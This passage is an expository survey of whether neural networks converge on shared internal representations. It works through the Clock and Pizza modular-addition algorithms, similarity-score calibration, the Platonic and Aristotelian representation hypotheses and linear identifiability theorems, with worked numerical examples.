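A defender of convergence can accept all these results, because the hypothesis covers only systems that perform many tasks, and choosing among three labels is a single narrow task. Models can keep using the word-overlap rule because few examples in MNLI contradict it. Pretraining on varied text should rule out far more shortcuts, but the differences between the five BERT pretraining runs suggest that it does not rule out all of them, and most deployed models then receive narrower training.

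### Adding on a circle in two ways

Clock arithmetic is useful for studying how networks reach the same answers through different computations, because researchers can test a network on every possible input. The Clock and Pizza algorithms, introduced earlier, both solve it. Neel Nanda and colleagues found the Clock algorithm in 2023 by analyzing small transformers trained on this task. *The Clock and the Pizza* later identified the Pizza algorithm in similar networks trained to add modulo 59. The steps are easier to follow with a smaller prime, 7.

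Both algorithms start by placing the numbers 0 to 6 at equal distances around a circle. Neighbouring numbers are 360° / 7 ≈ 51.4° apart. To compute 5 + 4, which is 2 modulo 7, the network represents each number by its two coordinates:

- 5 is at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97)
- 4 is at 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43)

The Clock algorithm adds the angles. The sum is 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. A network has only coordinates to work with, so it uses the standard formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum:

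- first coordinate: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22
- second coordinate: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

The number 2 lies at the point (−0.22, 0.97). The network scores each possible answer by how closely its direction matches this point. The correct answer, 2, gets a score of 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, each get 0.62, and all others get less.

The Pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers, which is (−0.56, −0.70). This point is in the direction 231.4°, half of 462.9°. Other pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints either in this direction or in the opposite one. The midpoint of 0 and 2, for example, is at 51.4°. Doubling either angle gives the same position on the circle, 102.9°. Each answer therefore has its own line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza, and the network finds the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on.

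The Clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers together, which attention makes possible. The Pizza algorithm needs only averages and absolute values, and a feed-forward layer can easily compute an absolute value because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In the experiments, a transformer with ordinary attention learned Clock, while one with attention fixed at a constant value learned Pizza.

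Both methods pick the right answer here, but their scores differ. If a and b are the two numbers, c is a possible answer and w is the angle between neighbours on the circle, then

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the distance from the centre of the circle to the midpoint between the two numbers. It shrinks when the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle.

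| Sum (always 2 modulo 7) | Clock score for 2 | Clock lead over nearest wrong answer | Pizza score for 2 | Pizza lead over nearest wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 5 + 4 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 0 + 2 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| 6 + 3 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

On a clock with 12 numbers, Pizza can fail completely. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so Pizza cannot distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. If the network modulo 7 also has a circle on which each number moves to twice its original position, then 6 and 3 move to positions 5 and 6, which are next to each other, and their Pizza score on this circle is 0.90.

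*The Clock and the Pizza* tests these formulas directly on networks reduced to a single circle at a time. In the network without ordinary attention, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for 75%. That network was only 33% accurate with one circle, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles its accuracy rose to 91%, compared with 100% for the network with ordinary attention.

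A second test compared how small changes to the vectors of the two input numbers affect the output. Pizza averages these vectors, so the same change to either one has the same effect. Clock multiplies the coordinates of one vector by those of the other, so the effects usually differ. On a scale where 1 means identical effects, the Pizza network scored 0.99 and the Clock network 0.33. Other networks placed the numbers along lines or looping curves instead of circles and used neither algorithm.

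### Whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats the Clock and Pizza algorithms as versions of one more abstract algorithm. It starts from the observation that individual neurons look much alike in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain feed-forward networks. As one input number increases, a neuron's response rises and falls in a wave. The frequency of the wave differs between neurons, but renumbering the inputs to give every wave the same frequency reveals the same pattern in neurons from all three kinds of network.

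The proposed common algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. Suppose the answer to a sum modulo 15 has remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5. The first remainder allows 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14, and the second allows 4, 9 or 14, so the answer must be 14. A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split into smaller factors, but the network can still combine several waves that each favour some answers over others, so that only the correct answer gets a high score from all of them.

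The analysis also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose the modulus is n and a network uses m frequencies chosen at random. The correct answer then scores m, because every wave peaks there. With probability at least ρ, it beats every wrong answer by more than δ × m if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 4.6, so five frequencies are enough. Eleven are enough for a modulus a thousand times larger. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The main exception is a network with one hidden layer and no learned vectors for its input numbers, which uses every available frequency (29 for a modulus of 59).

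This prediction gives the common description some content, since a sufficiently vague description would fit any network that adds correctly. But Clock and Pizza networks still differ. Pizza networks have lower scores for numbers on opposite sides of a circle, and they lose more accuracy when researchers remove all but a few circles. The common algorithm also does not specify which frequencies a network uses. The abstract description is enough to predict the answers of an intact network, but predicting what happens when someone alters the network also requires knowing whether it uses Clock or Pizza.

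Researchers can also report different algorithms because they interpret networks differently. In a related task, small networks learn to combine reorderings of a list. One team concluded that the networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Another team studied networks trained under identical conditions and found that they instead sort the reorderings into groups and combine information about which groups they belong to.

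### Equal outputs from differently organised networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues proposed a broader hypothesis, called fractured entangled representation, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). It holds that ordinary training tends to produce badly organised internal representations even when the outputs are good. "Fractured" means a network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, for instance by producing the two halves of a symmetrical face separately. "Entangled" means aspects that should be independent affect one another.

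Kumar and colleagues studied small networks that each draw a single picture by computing the colour at every position. Plotting a hidden unit's activity at every position gives another picture, which shows the unit's whole behaviour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked. The researchers then trained other networks to draw the same pictures, using ordinary gradient-based methods. The hidden units of the evolved networks divided the picture into sensible features, such as a regular symmetry, while those of the trained networks were far less orderly.

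Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, cite this work as evidence that agreement in behaviour does not imply shared internal structure. It is good evidence for that claim, but weaker evidence that LLMs reach different internal solutions, because the compared networks came from two very different procedures and each had to produce only one picture. Networks from two ordinary training runs might be disorganised in similar ways. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the problem may also affect large models, but their experiments do not test this.

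A system's behaviour does not always determine its internal structure. In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) proves this for machines that have hidden states, receive inputs and produce outputs with certain probabilities. Some structural differences are superficial. For example, a two-state machine and a four-state machine can both print 0 and 1 in alternation, and merging pairs of states turns the larger machine into the smaller one. But some other behaviours have implementations that cannot be mapped onto each other even approximately. Cifuentes also proves that, for two restricted classes of machine, the smallest machines with nearly the same behaviour must have nearly the same structure. Whether this result favours convergence in LLMs depends on whether they contain machines of these classes, and on how close those machines are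 to the smallest ones.

### Where the two views part

Models could agree on the main categories of things in the world and still differ in the finer details of how they represent or use them. Koepke and colleagues find such a pattern between image and language models, which share broad categories but arrange the items within a category differently. Proponents of convergence emphasise the shared part and proponents of multiplicity the rest. They disagree on several questions that evidence can help to answer:

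- How much of a high similarity score reflects shared structure, and how much comes from the choice of score, the number of inputs or chance?
- If two models make the same predictions, what else about them must be the same?
- Does pretraining on very large and varied text leave only one solution within reach, or do runs with different seeds still arrive at different ones?
- Do models with similar representations also share features and steps of reasoning?
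- Does fine-tuning make models more alike inside, or only in what they write?
- Do the remaining differences affect behaviour that matters?

Ordinary test scores are a poor guide to the last question. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that one-billion-parameter models pretrained on the same data with different seeds, then given the same safety training, differ in which unusual prompts they refuse.

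## Whether similarity scores show convergence

Most of the evidence for convergence consists of similarity scores, and a score can rise for reasons unrelated to what two models have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* identifies model width and depth as two such reasons. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so they can appear more alike than smaller ones even if they are not.

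### How size raises a score

The width of a model, d, is the number of values in each activation vector. Suppose two models produce random, unrelated vectors for the same n inputs. When d is large, each model's vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so each input is similar only to itself. The two similarity matrices that CKA compares then both have large values on the diagonal and small values elsewhere, and this shared pattern raises the score.

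The chance level of CKA grows in proportion to d/n while the width d is small compared with the number of inputs n. For random vectors whose d coordinates all vary equally, it is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, a width of 768 gives 0.43 and a width of 8,192 gives 0.89. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance levels are lower but still rise with width.

The chance level of mKNN does not depend on the models' width. If two models are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one model has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, where n is the number of inputs. The expected score is therefore also k/(n − 1).

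*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that width also inflates CKA between models that share part of their signal. For example, if a pair's CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs, the score measured on a fixed number of inputs still approaches 1 as the models become wider.

Deeper models have more chances of a high score when researchers report the highest score over all pairs of layers, as Huh and colleagues did. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs, while a 32-layer and a 40-layer model offer 1,280. If scores for unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest of 144 would average about 0.15 and the highest of 1,280 about 0.17. The real increase is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

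### Null calibration

Null calibration rescales a similarity score against the values it takes when researchers randomly mismatch the inputs between the two models. The *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* project page describes the procedure in four steps, which usually use a significance level of 5%:

1. Compute the score s for the correctly matched inputs.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its vector for "dog" might be matched with the other model's vector for "squid", and compute the score again. Repeat this K times.
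3. Put all K + 1 scores in ascending order and find the one at position 0.95 × (K + 1), rounded up. This is the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, it is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. Compute the calibrated score, max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0].

A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score of 1 remains 1.

In the earlier example with five animal words, the two models had an mKNN of 0.8. There are only 120 ways to match five words with five words, so we can check them all.

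| mKNN | Number of matchings |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 24 |
| 0.4 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 16 |

The threshold is the 114th score from the bottom, which is 0.8, so the calibrated score is (0.8 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0. Eight of the 120 matchings, or 6.7%, score as high as the correct one, so the apparently high score of 0.8 gives little evidence that the two models are related.

Calibration can also reverse a comparison. In this invented example, the wider pair has the higher raw score but the lower calibrated one:

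| Pair of models | Raw CKA | Threshold | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Wide | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

When researchers report the highest similarity score among many pairs of layers, they have to calibrate that maximum, because searching more pairs tends to produce a higher score by chance. They apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model, record the highest score over all pairs, and repeat, then set the threshold from these maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum does not remove the inflation.

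In tests on artificial data, calibration kept the false positive rate for unrelated representations at or below 5%, as intended, and still detected real similarity when the shared signal was strong enough. Its results also closely matched those of a correction that other researchers had derived specifically for CKA. The 5% limit is guaranteed only if the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several sentences from one article, the shuffles have to preserve the groups.

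### What remains after calibration

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeats Huh and colleagues' comparison of images and captions on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same families of language models. For each score, it measures how strongly similarity to the vision models correlates with the language models' capability.

| Score | What it compares | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation, calibrated |
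|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Similarities between all pairs of inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | Positions of the inputs after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | Which inputs are nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Much of the apparent global trend therefore came from the size of the models, while the trend in shared neighbours hardly changed. A version of CKA that gives most weight to very close inputs showed no agreement between models after calibration. The study concludes that models increasingly have the same inputs as neighbours, but not the same distances between them, and calls this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

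The Aristotelian hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one. Two models with the same overall geometry must give each input the same neighbours, but the reverse is not true. A comparison of language models with video models showed the same pattern, although the neighbour trend was clear only for the larger video models.

The evidence against global convergence is less decisive than the evidence for shared neighbours. The study reports no systematic increase in calibrated CKA with scale, but a correlation of 0.45 is still positive. Shi and colleagues' objection that the correction can remove a real global trend also applies here. Calibration shows that some agreement exceeds chance, but not how detailed that agreement is.

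### How local the neighbourhoods are

An input's nearest neighbour depends on what else is in the collection. Among 1,024 varied images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be another vehicle, and the photograph's caption may have the same neighbour. Among millions of images, the closest photograph might show a car from the same angle, while the closest caption might name the same make of car. Both neighbours are reasonable, but they belong to different image-caption pairs.

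Koepke and colleagues tested this by keeping the same 1,024 queries but looking for their neighbours among more items. They compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA.

| Items searched | mKNN, k = 1 | mKNN, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

With 15 million items, two representations share on average less than 1% of each item's ten nearest neighbours. This is still far above the chance rate of less than one in a million, but identical representations would share all their nearest neighbours however many items were compared.

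The score remained stable when k, the number of neighbours, was kept at 1% of the collection. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are also about 1%, so the original score measured agreement at this coarse level. Among one million items, the trend with capability disappeared with 10 neighbours and returned with 10,000, which is again 1%. Koepke and colleagues therefore suggest that the local agreement that survived calibration and the global agreement that did not both reflect the same coarse overlap.

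A larger collection might reduce agreement between any two models, so the researchers also compared models of the same kind. OpenLLaMA models with 3 and 13 billion parameters had the same nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of inputs at every collection size up to one million items. Two sizes of DINOv2 agreed on 35% to 45% of inputs. Agreement between DINOv2 and another vision model, CLIP, was lower but also fairly stable. The decline in agreement between image and text models is therefore not an inevitable result of searching more items. The decline also persisted with other models, with layers chosen afresh for each collection, and with new image descriptions of about 500 words.

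Another of their experiments shows that mKNN can fall even when the overall arrangement barely changes. When they gave each caption up to 12 matching images instead of one, an image's nearest neighbours were often other images for the same caption, which the caption itself could not have as neighbours. With 10 neighbours, mKNN fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. A low mKNN can therefore reflect the number of images per caption, and researchers need both kinds of score to recognise this.

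Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend continues in newer language models. They fitted a line to the models in the original study and used it to predict how similar stronger models would be to DINOv2. On tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, the line predicted worse than the newer models' average similarity did. Its R² ranged from −1.75 to −0.58, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than the average. Similarity seemed to have levelled off, and excluding fine-tuned models did not change this.

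The result depends on how one measures capability. When the measure was success at predicting Wikipedia text or choosing plausible endings for everyday situations, R² was 0.49 and 0.30 respectively, so the old trend continued in part. The vision models also all came from the DINOv2 family, and a limit in those models could keep the scores down. It is not known whether similarity would rise further if both kinds of model improved.

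### Coarse categories and fine order

Koepke and colleagues studied what images and text share, using ImageNet photographs, which are sorted into 1,000 classes, and generated descriptions. Besides CKA, they used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. CKA depends mainly on the few directions along which a model's activations vary most, whereas RSA gives every pair's rank equal weight.

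Agreement between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of the agreement between vision models under CKA, but only 51% to 58% under RSA. When each representation was reduced to its strongest directions, RSA peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. The remaining directions ordered inputs consistently within each model, so they were not simply noise, but the order differed between vision and language models.

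Agreement between vision and language models rose with longer descriptions but stopped improving at 100 to 250 words, when it was still well below the agreement between models of the same kind. Missing detail in short captions therefore explains part of the difference between vision and language models, but apparently not all of it.

### Which inputs are related, and how far apart they are

You and colleagues question the Aristotelian hypothesis for a different reason. mKNN is local and uses only the identities of neighbours, while CKA is global and uses numerical similarities, so comparing the two scores changes two things at once. To separate these two differences, You and colleagues needed a global score that ignores distances.

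They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs without forming a loop. One can build it by considering possible links from shortest to longest and adding each one that joins two separate groups. A tree for n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common. In the example with five animal words, the trees are:

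- model X: dog–cat, cat–wolf, wolf–jellyfish, jellyfish–squid
- model Y: cat–dog, dog–wolf, wolf–jellyfish, jellyfish–squid

Three of the four links are the same, so the score is 0.75.

The tree score generally increased with capability on the same 204 pairs of vision and language models, even after calibration. Its rank correlation with mKNN was 0.968. You et al. conclude that models converge on relations between inputs at both local and global scales.

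The tree score alone cannot support a conclusion this strong, because the tree partly reflects local neighbourhoods. It always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. One link can be the nearest-neighbour link for at most two inputs, so at least half of the links in any tree connect nearest neighbours. This explains some of the close correspondence with mKNN. The tree also captures some global structure through the links that join separate groups, but other kinds of global structure might behave differently.

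You and colleagues then required distances to match as well. They first put the distances in both models on a common scale, then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

where D_X and D_Y are its distances in the two models. Here τ sets how much disagreement is acceptable and is unrelated to the threshold used in calibration. If a distance is 10% larger in one model, its weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost 0 for τ = 0.01.

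| τ | Local agreement retained | Global agreement retained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The decline is unsurprising, since a stricter test must give lower scores. It is more informative that scores also rose less with model capability as the test became stricter, at both scales. More capable models agreed more on which inputs belong together, but their agreement on exact distances improved much less. You and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured distances in a way that allowed for curvature in the representations, and when they compared video with text.

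### Agreement between language models

Language models all receive the same kind of information, so comparisons between images and text may underestimate how much these models have in common. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 language models directly, including older models that read text in both directions, versions of GPT-2, and models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. It used the second-to-last layer of each model to avoid inflating the similarity scores by searching for the best layers.

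Their method, neighbourhood-weighted RSA, measures local and global agreement with the same kind of correlation. It ranks all pairs of sentences by distance in each model, then correlates the ranks of only those pairs in which one sentence is a near neighbour of the other in at least one model. Widening the neighbourhood adds pairs that are farther apart, and when it includes every pair, the score is ordinary RSA.

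| Neighbourhood, as a share of all sentences | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 0.10 |
| 20% | about 0.31 |
| All | about 0.53 |

The models therefore agree much more on broad arrangement than on the order of distances among similar sentences. The method can also produce the opposite result. In an artificial example that kept the arrangement inside each group but changed the groups' positions, local agreement was 1.00 and global agreement was 0.14. Still, part of the difference between the models' local and global agreement may arise because nearby pairs have a narrower range of distances, and the same amount of noise lowers a correlation more when the values differ less.

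Wu and Khosla also applied ordinary RSA within groups of sentences that share linguistic properties. Such sentences need not be close together in a model. Agreement between models was 0.50 among sentences with the same meaning and 0.33 among sentences with the same grammatical form, compared with 0.48 across varied sentences. The models therefore do not agree only because they all separate unrelated topics.

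Counterfactual RSA tests which properties of a sentence contribute to the agreement between two models. Model A receives the original sentences, and model B receives both the originals and altered versions. The method measures the distance in model B from each original sentence to the altered versions of the others, then compares these distances with those between the originals in model A. If altering the sentences lowers the agreement, the agreement depended on something that the alteration changed.

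Adding or removing a negation had the largest effect, lowering agreement from 0.43 to 0.18. For example, "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" became "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel". Exchanging roles, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", made almost no difference, and neither did the tested changes in sentence order and embedded clauses. Word changes could explain part of this contrast, because the negation examples changed some words while the role swaps kept them all. Wu and Khosla argue that individual words cannot fully explain it, because the effect of negation grew in later layers.

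Word order does matter in other tests. Paraphrasing the sentences for one model lowered agreement only from 0.47 to 0.44, but scrambling their words lowered it to 0.22. When both models received the same lists of invented words, agreement was still 0.31. Much of the similarity between language models therefore does not depend on understanding meaningful sentences.

Koepke and colleagues found much higher agreement between language models. Six models from different families ranked descriptions within the same ImageNet class almost identically, with RSA between 0.94 and 0.98. They searched for the best pair of layers and used detailed descriptions of photographs, whereas Wu and Khosla used a fixed layer, a more varied set of models and general web text. The choice of descriptions seems to matter considerably. On the original short Wikipedia captions, one pair of language models from different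 families had an RSA of only 0.75, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 between language models on generated descriptions. The average agreement of 0.53 is therefore specific to one choice of models, layers and text.

### Shared geometry of outputs

Researchers can also compare the predictions that models make. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, treats each model's probabilities for the next token as a point and measures the distances between these points for many passages. The Fisher–Rao distance between two probability distributions p and q is

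distance = 2 × arccos(Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ))

If there are only two possible tokens, the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) are 0.28 apart, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are 1.85 apart. The distances between a model's predictions for different passages form a table, and Picozzi correlates the rankings in these tables across models. The models can have different vocabularies, because each distance compares two predictions by the same model.

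Picozzi compared ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including transformers and two other kinds of architecture. Average agreement was 0.88 for outputs, 0.62 for middle-layer activations and 0.61 for last-layer activations. Differences in how models split text into tokens did not seem to explain the output result. When he converted every prediction into probabilities for the first byte of the next text, agreement between models that split text differently was 0.91. Removing the effects of spelling or of common short word sequences left at least 98% of the original agreement.

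Picozzi finds that even with a score of 0.88, the models' predictions often differ substantially on individual passages, but that these differences largely leave the order of distances between passages unchanged. The result also concerns outputs, which training directly adjusts to fit text, so it is not evidence that the models compute those outputs in the same way. His score of about 0.6 for activations is closer to Wu and Khosla's 0.53 than to the very high values in Koepke and colleagues' test.

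### Why the findings seem to conflict

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* finds that the trend in local agreement holds up better after calibration than the trend in global agreement, whereas Wu and Khosla find that global agreement is much stronger. These findings can both be true because the first is about how agreement changes with model capability and the second is about how high it is. For example, local agreement could rise from 0.05 in weak models to 0.15 in strong ones while global agreement stays at 0.50. The actual mKNN scores between images and text are also low, even though they clearly rise with capability.

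How local a comparison is also depends on the number of items. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 items but 0.00007% of 15 million. The Aristotelian hypothesis has support at the coarser scale, where neighbours often share little more than a broad category. Koepke and colleagues' results are evidence against extending it to fine distinctions between images and text.

These results are not evidence against convergence among language models, since the two OpenLLaMA models still shared most of their nearest neighbours among a million items. But those models belong to one family, and a pair from different developers might agree less. Wu and Khosla found low local scores in a more varied group of models, although their smallest neighbourhoods contain 0.5% of the sentences and their score compares the order of distances instead of counting shared neighbours. The calibrated studies measured capability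 trends only between language models and models of images or video, so they don't show whether language models also become more like one another as they improve.

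## What must match when two models make the same predictions

If two language models gave every token the same probability after every possible text, their final-layer representations would have to match up to a linear map. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this for a broad family of models that includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT. Unlike a similarity score, the result does not depend on which test inputs are chosen, but it assumes conditions that real models do not fully meet.

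### From equal predictions to a linear map

The last step of a language model combines two kinds of vector. The context vector f(x) is the final-layer representation of the text x so far. The token vector g(y) is the part of the output matrix that belongs to token y. Their inner product is the token's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(z))

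where the sum runs over all tokens z in the vocabulary. Suppose models A and B give identical probabilities and both use vectors with d coordinates. The proof has four steps:

1. Choose a reference token y₀ and any other token y. The ratio p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x) is the same in both models, and the sum in the denominator cancels out of it.
2. Taking logarithms gives f_A(x) · [g_A(y) − g_A(y₀)] = f_B(x) · [g_B(y) − g_B(y₀)].
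3. Repeat this for d different tokens y, and make the differences in square brackets the columns of two matrices, L_A and L_B. The d equations become L_Aᵀ f_A(x) = L_Bᵀ f_B(x).
4. If L_B is invertible, then f_B(x) = (L_Bᵀ)⁻¹ L_Aᵀ f_A(x).

The matrix in the last step contains only token vectors, so the same linear map works for every text. If L_A is also invertible, so is the map.

Invertibility requires the differences between token vectors to point in d independent directions, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This takes at least d + 1 tokens, and language models easily have that many. The smallest version of GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and vectors with 768 coordinates. The proof places no restriction on how the models compute f(x), so the models may differ in architecture and number of layers.

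### A two-dimensional example

Two models, A and B, might share a vocabulary of three tokens, "sun", "rain" and "snow". In model A the tokens' vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). In model B they are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1).

| Text so far | Context vector in A | Context vector in B | Probability of sun, rain, snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast for tomorrow is | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.42 |
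| In January the mountains get | (1, 2.5) | (0.5, 2) | 0.06, 0.17, 0.77 |
| Take an umbrella because of the | (3, 1) | (1.5, −0.5) | 0.04, 0.84, 0.11 |

Both models give the same probabilities. For example, the score of "rain" for the umbrella text is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3 in model A and 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 0 = 3 in model B. If a and b are the context vectors in A and B, and "sun" is the reference token, the equations in step 3 are 2b₁ = a₁ and b₁ + b₂ = a₂. Solving them gives b₁ = a₁/2 and b₂ = a₂ − a₁/2, which holds for every row of the table.

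A linear map can stretch some directions more than others, so two models that make identical predictions may not get a perfect similarity score. The nearest neighbour of the forecast text is the mountain text in model A, at a distance of 1.5, and the umbrella text in model B, at a distance of 1.41. mKNN with one neighbour per text is 0.67, and CKA is 0.94.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a better-suited measure. It finds the linear combinations of two models' activations that correlate most strongly. The average correlation is 1 if the two representations are invertible linear maps of each other. Roeder and colleagues applied a version of CCA to four sizes of GPT-2, using about 2,000 sentences. Correlations between the models were much stronger at the last layer than at the earlier layers tested. The theorem does not strictly apply to this comparison, because the four models have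 different widths and make different predictions. In small image models, the correlation rose with the amount of training data and the number of hidden units.

### Models with spare dimensions

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the theorem that needs neither the diversity condition nor equal widths. If two models make identical predictions, the parts of their representations that affect the scores must match up to an invertible linear map. These parts have the same number of dimensions in both models, but the rest can differ arbitrarily. For example, if model A's context vectors had a third coordinate and every token vector had a zero there, that coordinate would never affect a score, so it could take any value.

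The result helps explain why researchers keep finding the same linear patterns in different language models. For example, a linear formula applied to the vector for a text may give the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would produce if someone appended the question "Is the text written in English?". If the formula uses only the part of the representation that affects the scores, then among models with the same predictions, it works in all of them or in none.

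Another pattern is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" runs parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". In the part of the token vectors that matters for predictions, this is equivalent to a statement about probabilities:

log [p(easy | x) / p(easiest | x)] = β × log [p(lucky | x) / p(luckiest | x)]

for every text x and one fixed number β. Two models with equal predictions must therefore share the pattern in that part, though the full vectors may be parallel in only one of them.

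Both theorems require the models to share a vocabulary, and models from different developers often don't. Training on the same data also does not guarantee equal predictions. Marconato and colleagues point out that softmax gives every sequence a nonzero probability, while some sequences never occur in real text, so no such model can match the true distribution exactly. In practice, *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that small Pythia models that differ only in seed still make different predictions at the end of training.

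The theorems also apply only to the final layer. Equal outputs do not determine how the earlier layers compute the context vector. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes extending the theory to those layers as an open problem.

### Nearly equal predictions with different representations

One might expect models with nearly equal predictions to have nearly matching representations. Nielsen and colleagues proved that this can fail when one measures the difference between predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

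KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) × log [p(y) / q(y)]

KL divergence is 0 if two distributions are identical. It is the natural measure to try first, because lowering the usual training loss also lowers the KL divergence between the data distribution and the model's predictions.

Their construction moves the tokens to new positions and moves each context vector along with its most likely token. It works with as few as two coordinates and four tokens, which we can place at the points of a compass:

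| Direction | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| North | cat | cat |
| East | dog | car |
| South | car | dog |
| West | truck | truck |

All the token vectors have length ρ. Each context vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as the vector of the most likely token. If "cat" is the most likely token, it has a score of ρ in both models. Model A gives "dog" a score of 0 and "car" a score of −ρ, while model B swaps these two scores. The two models therefore have the same most likely token but rank the unlikely tokens differently.

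| Token length ρ | Probability of the best token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.129 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 |

As ρ grows, the unlikely tokens lose nearly all their probability, so the models' disagreement about them hardly affects the KL divergence. The context vectors do not change. In model A, the context vectors for "cat" and "car" point in opposite directions, but in model B they are at right angles. A linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite, so no linear map can turn one model's context vectors into the other's.

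In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening the token vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001. Something similar could happen in language models, because often only a few next tokens are plausible and tens of thousands have almost no probability. The proof shows that such pairs of models exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them.

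Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained an image classifier whose final representation had only two coordinates. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another it lay between cars and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but an average canonical correlation of only 0.55. The KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, so they performed about equally well without making nearly the same predictions. Two coordinates also give ten classes much less room than a language model's hundreds or thousands of dimensions give its tokens.

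### Distances that restore the guarantee

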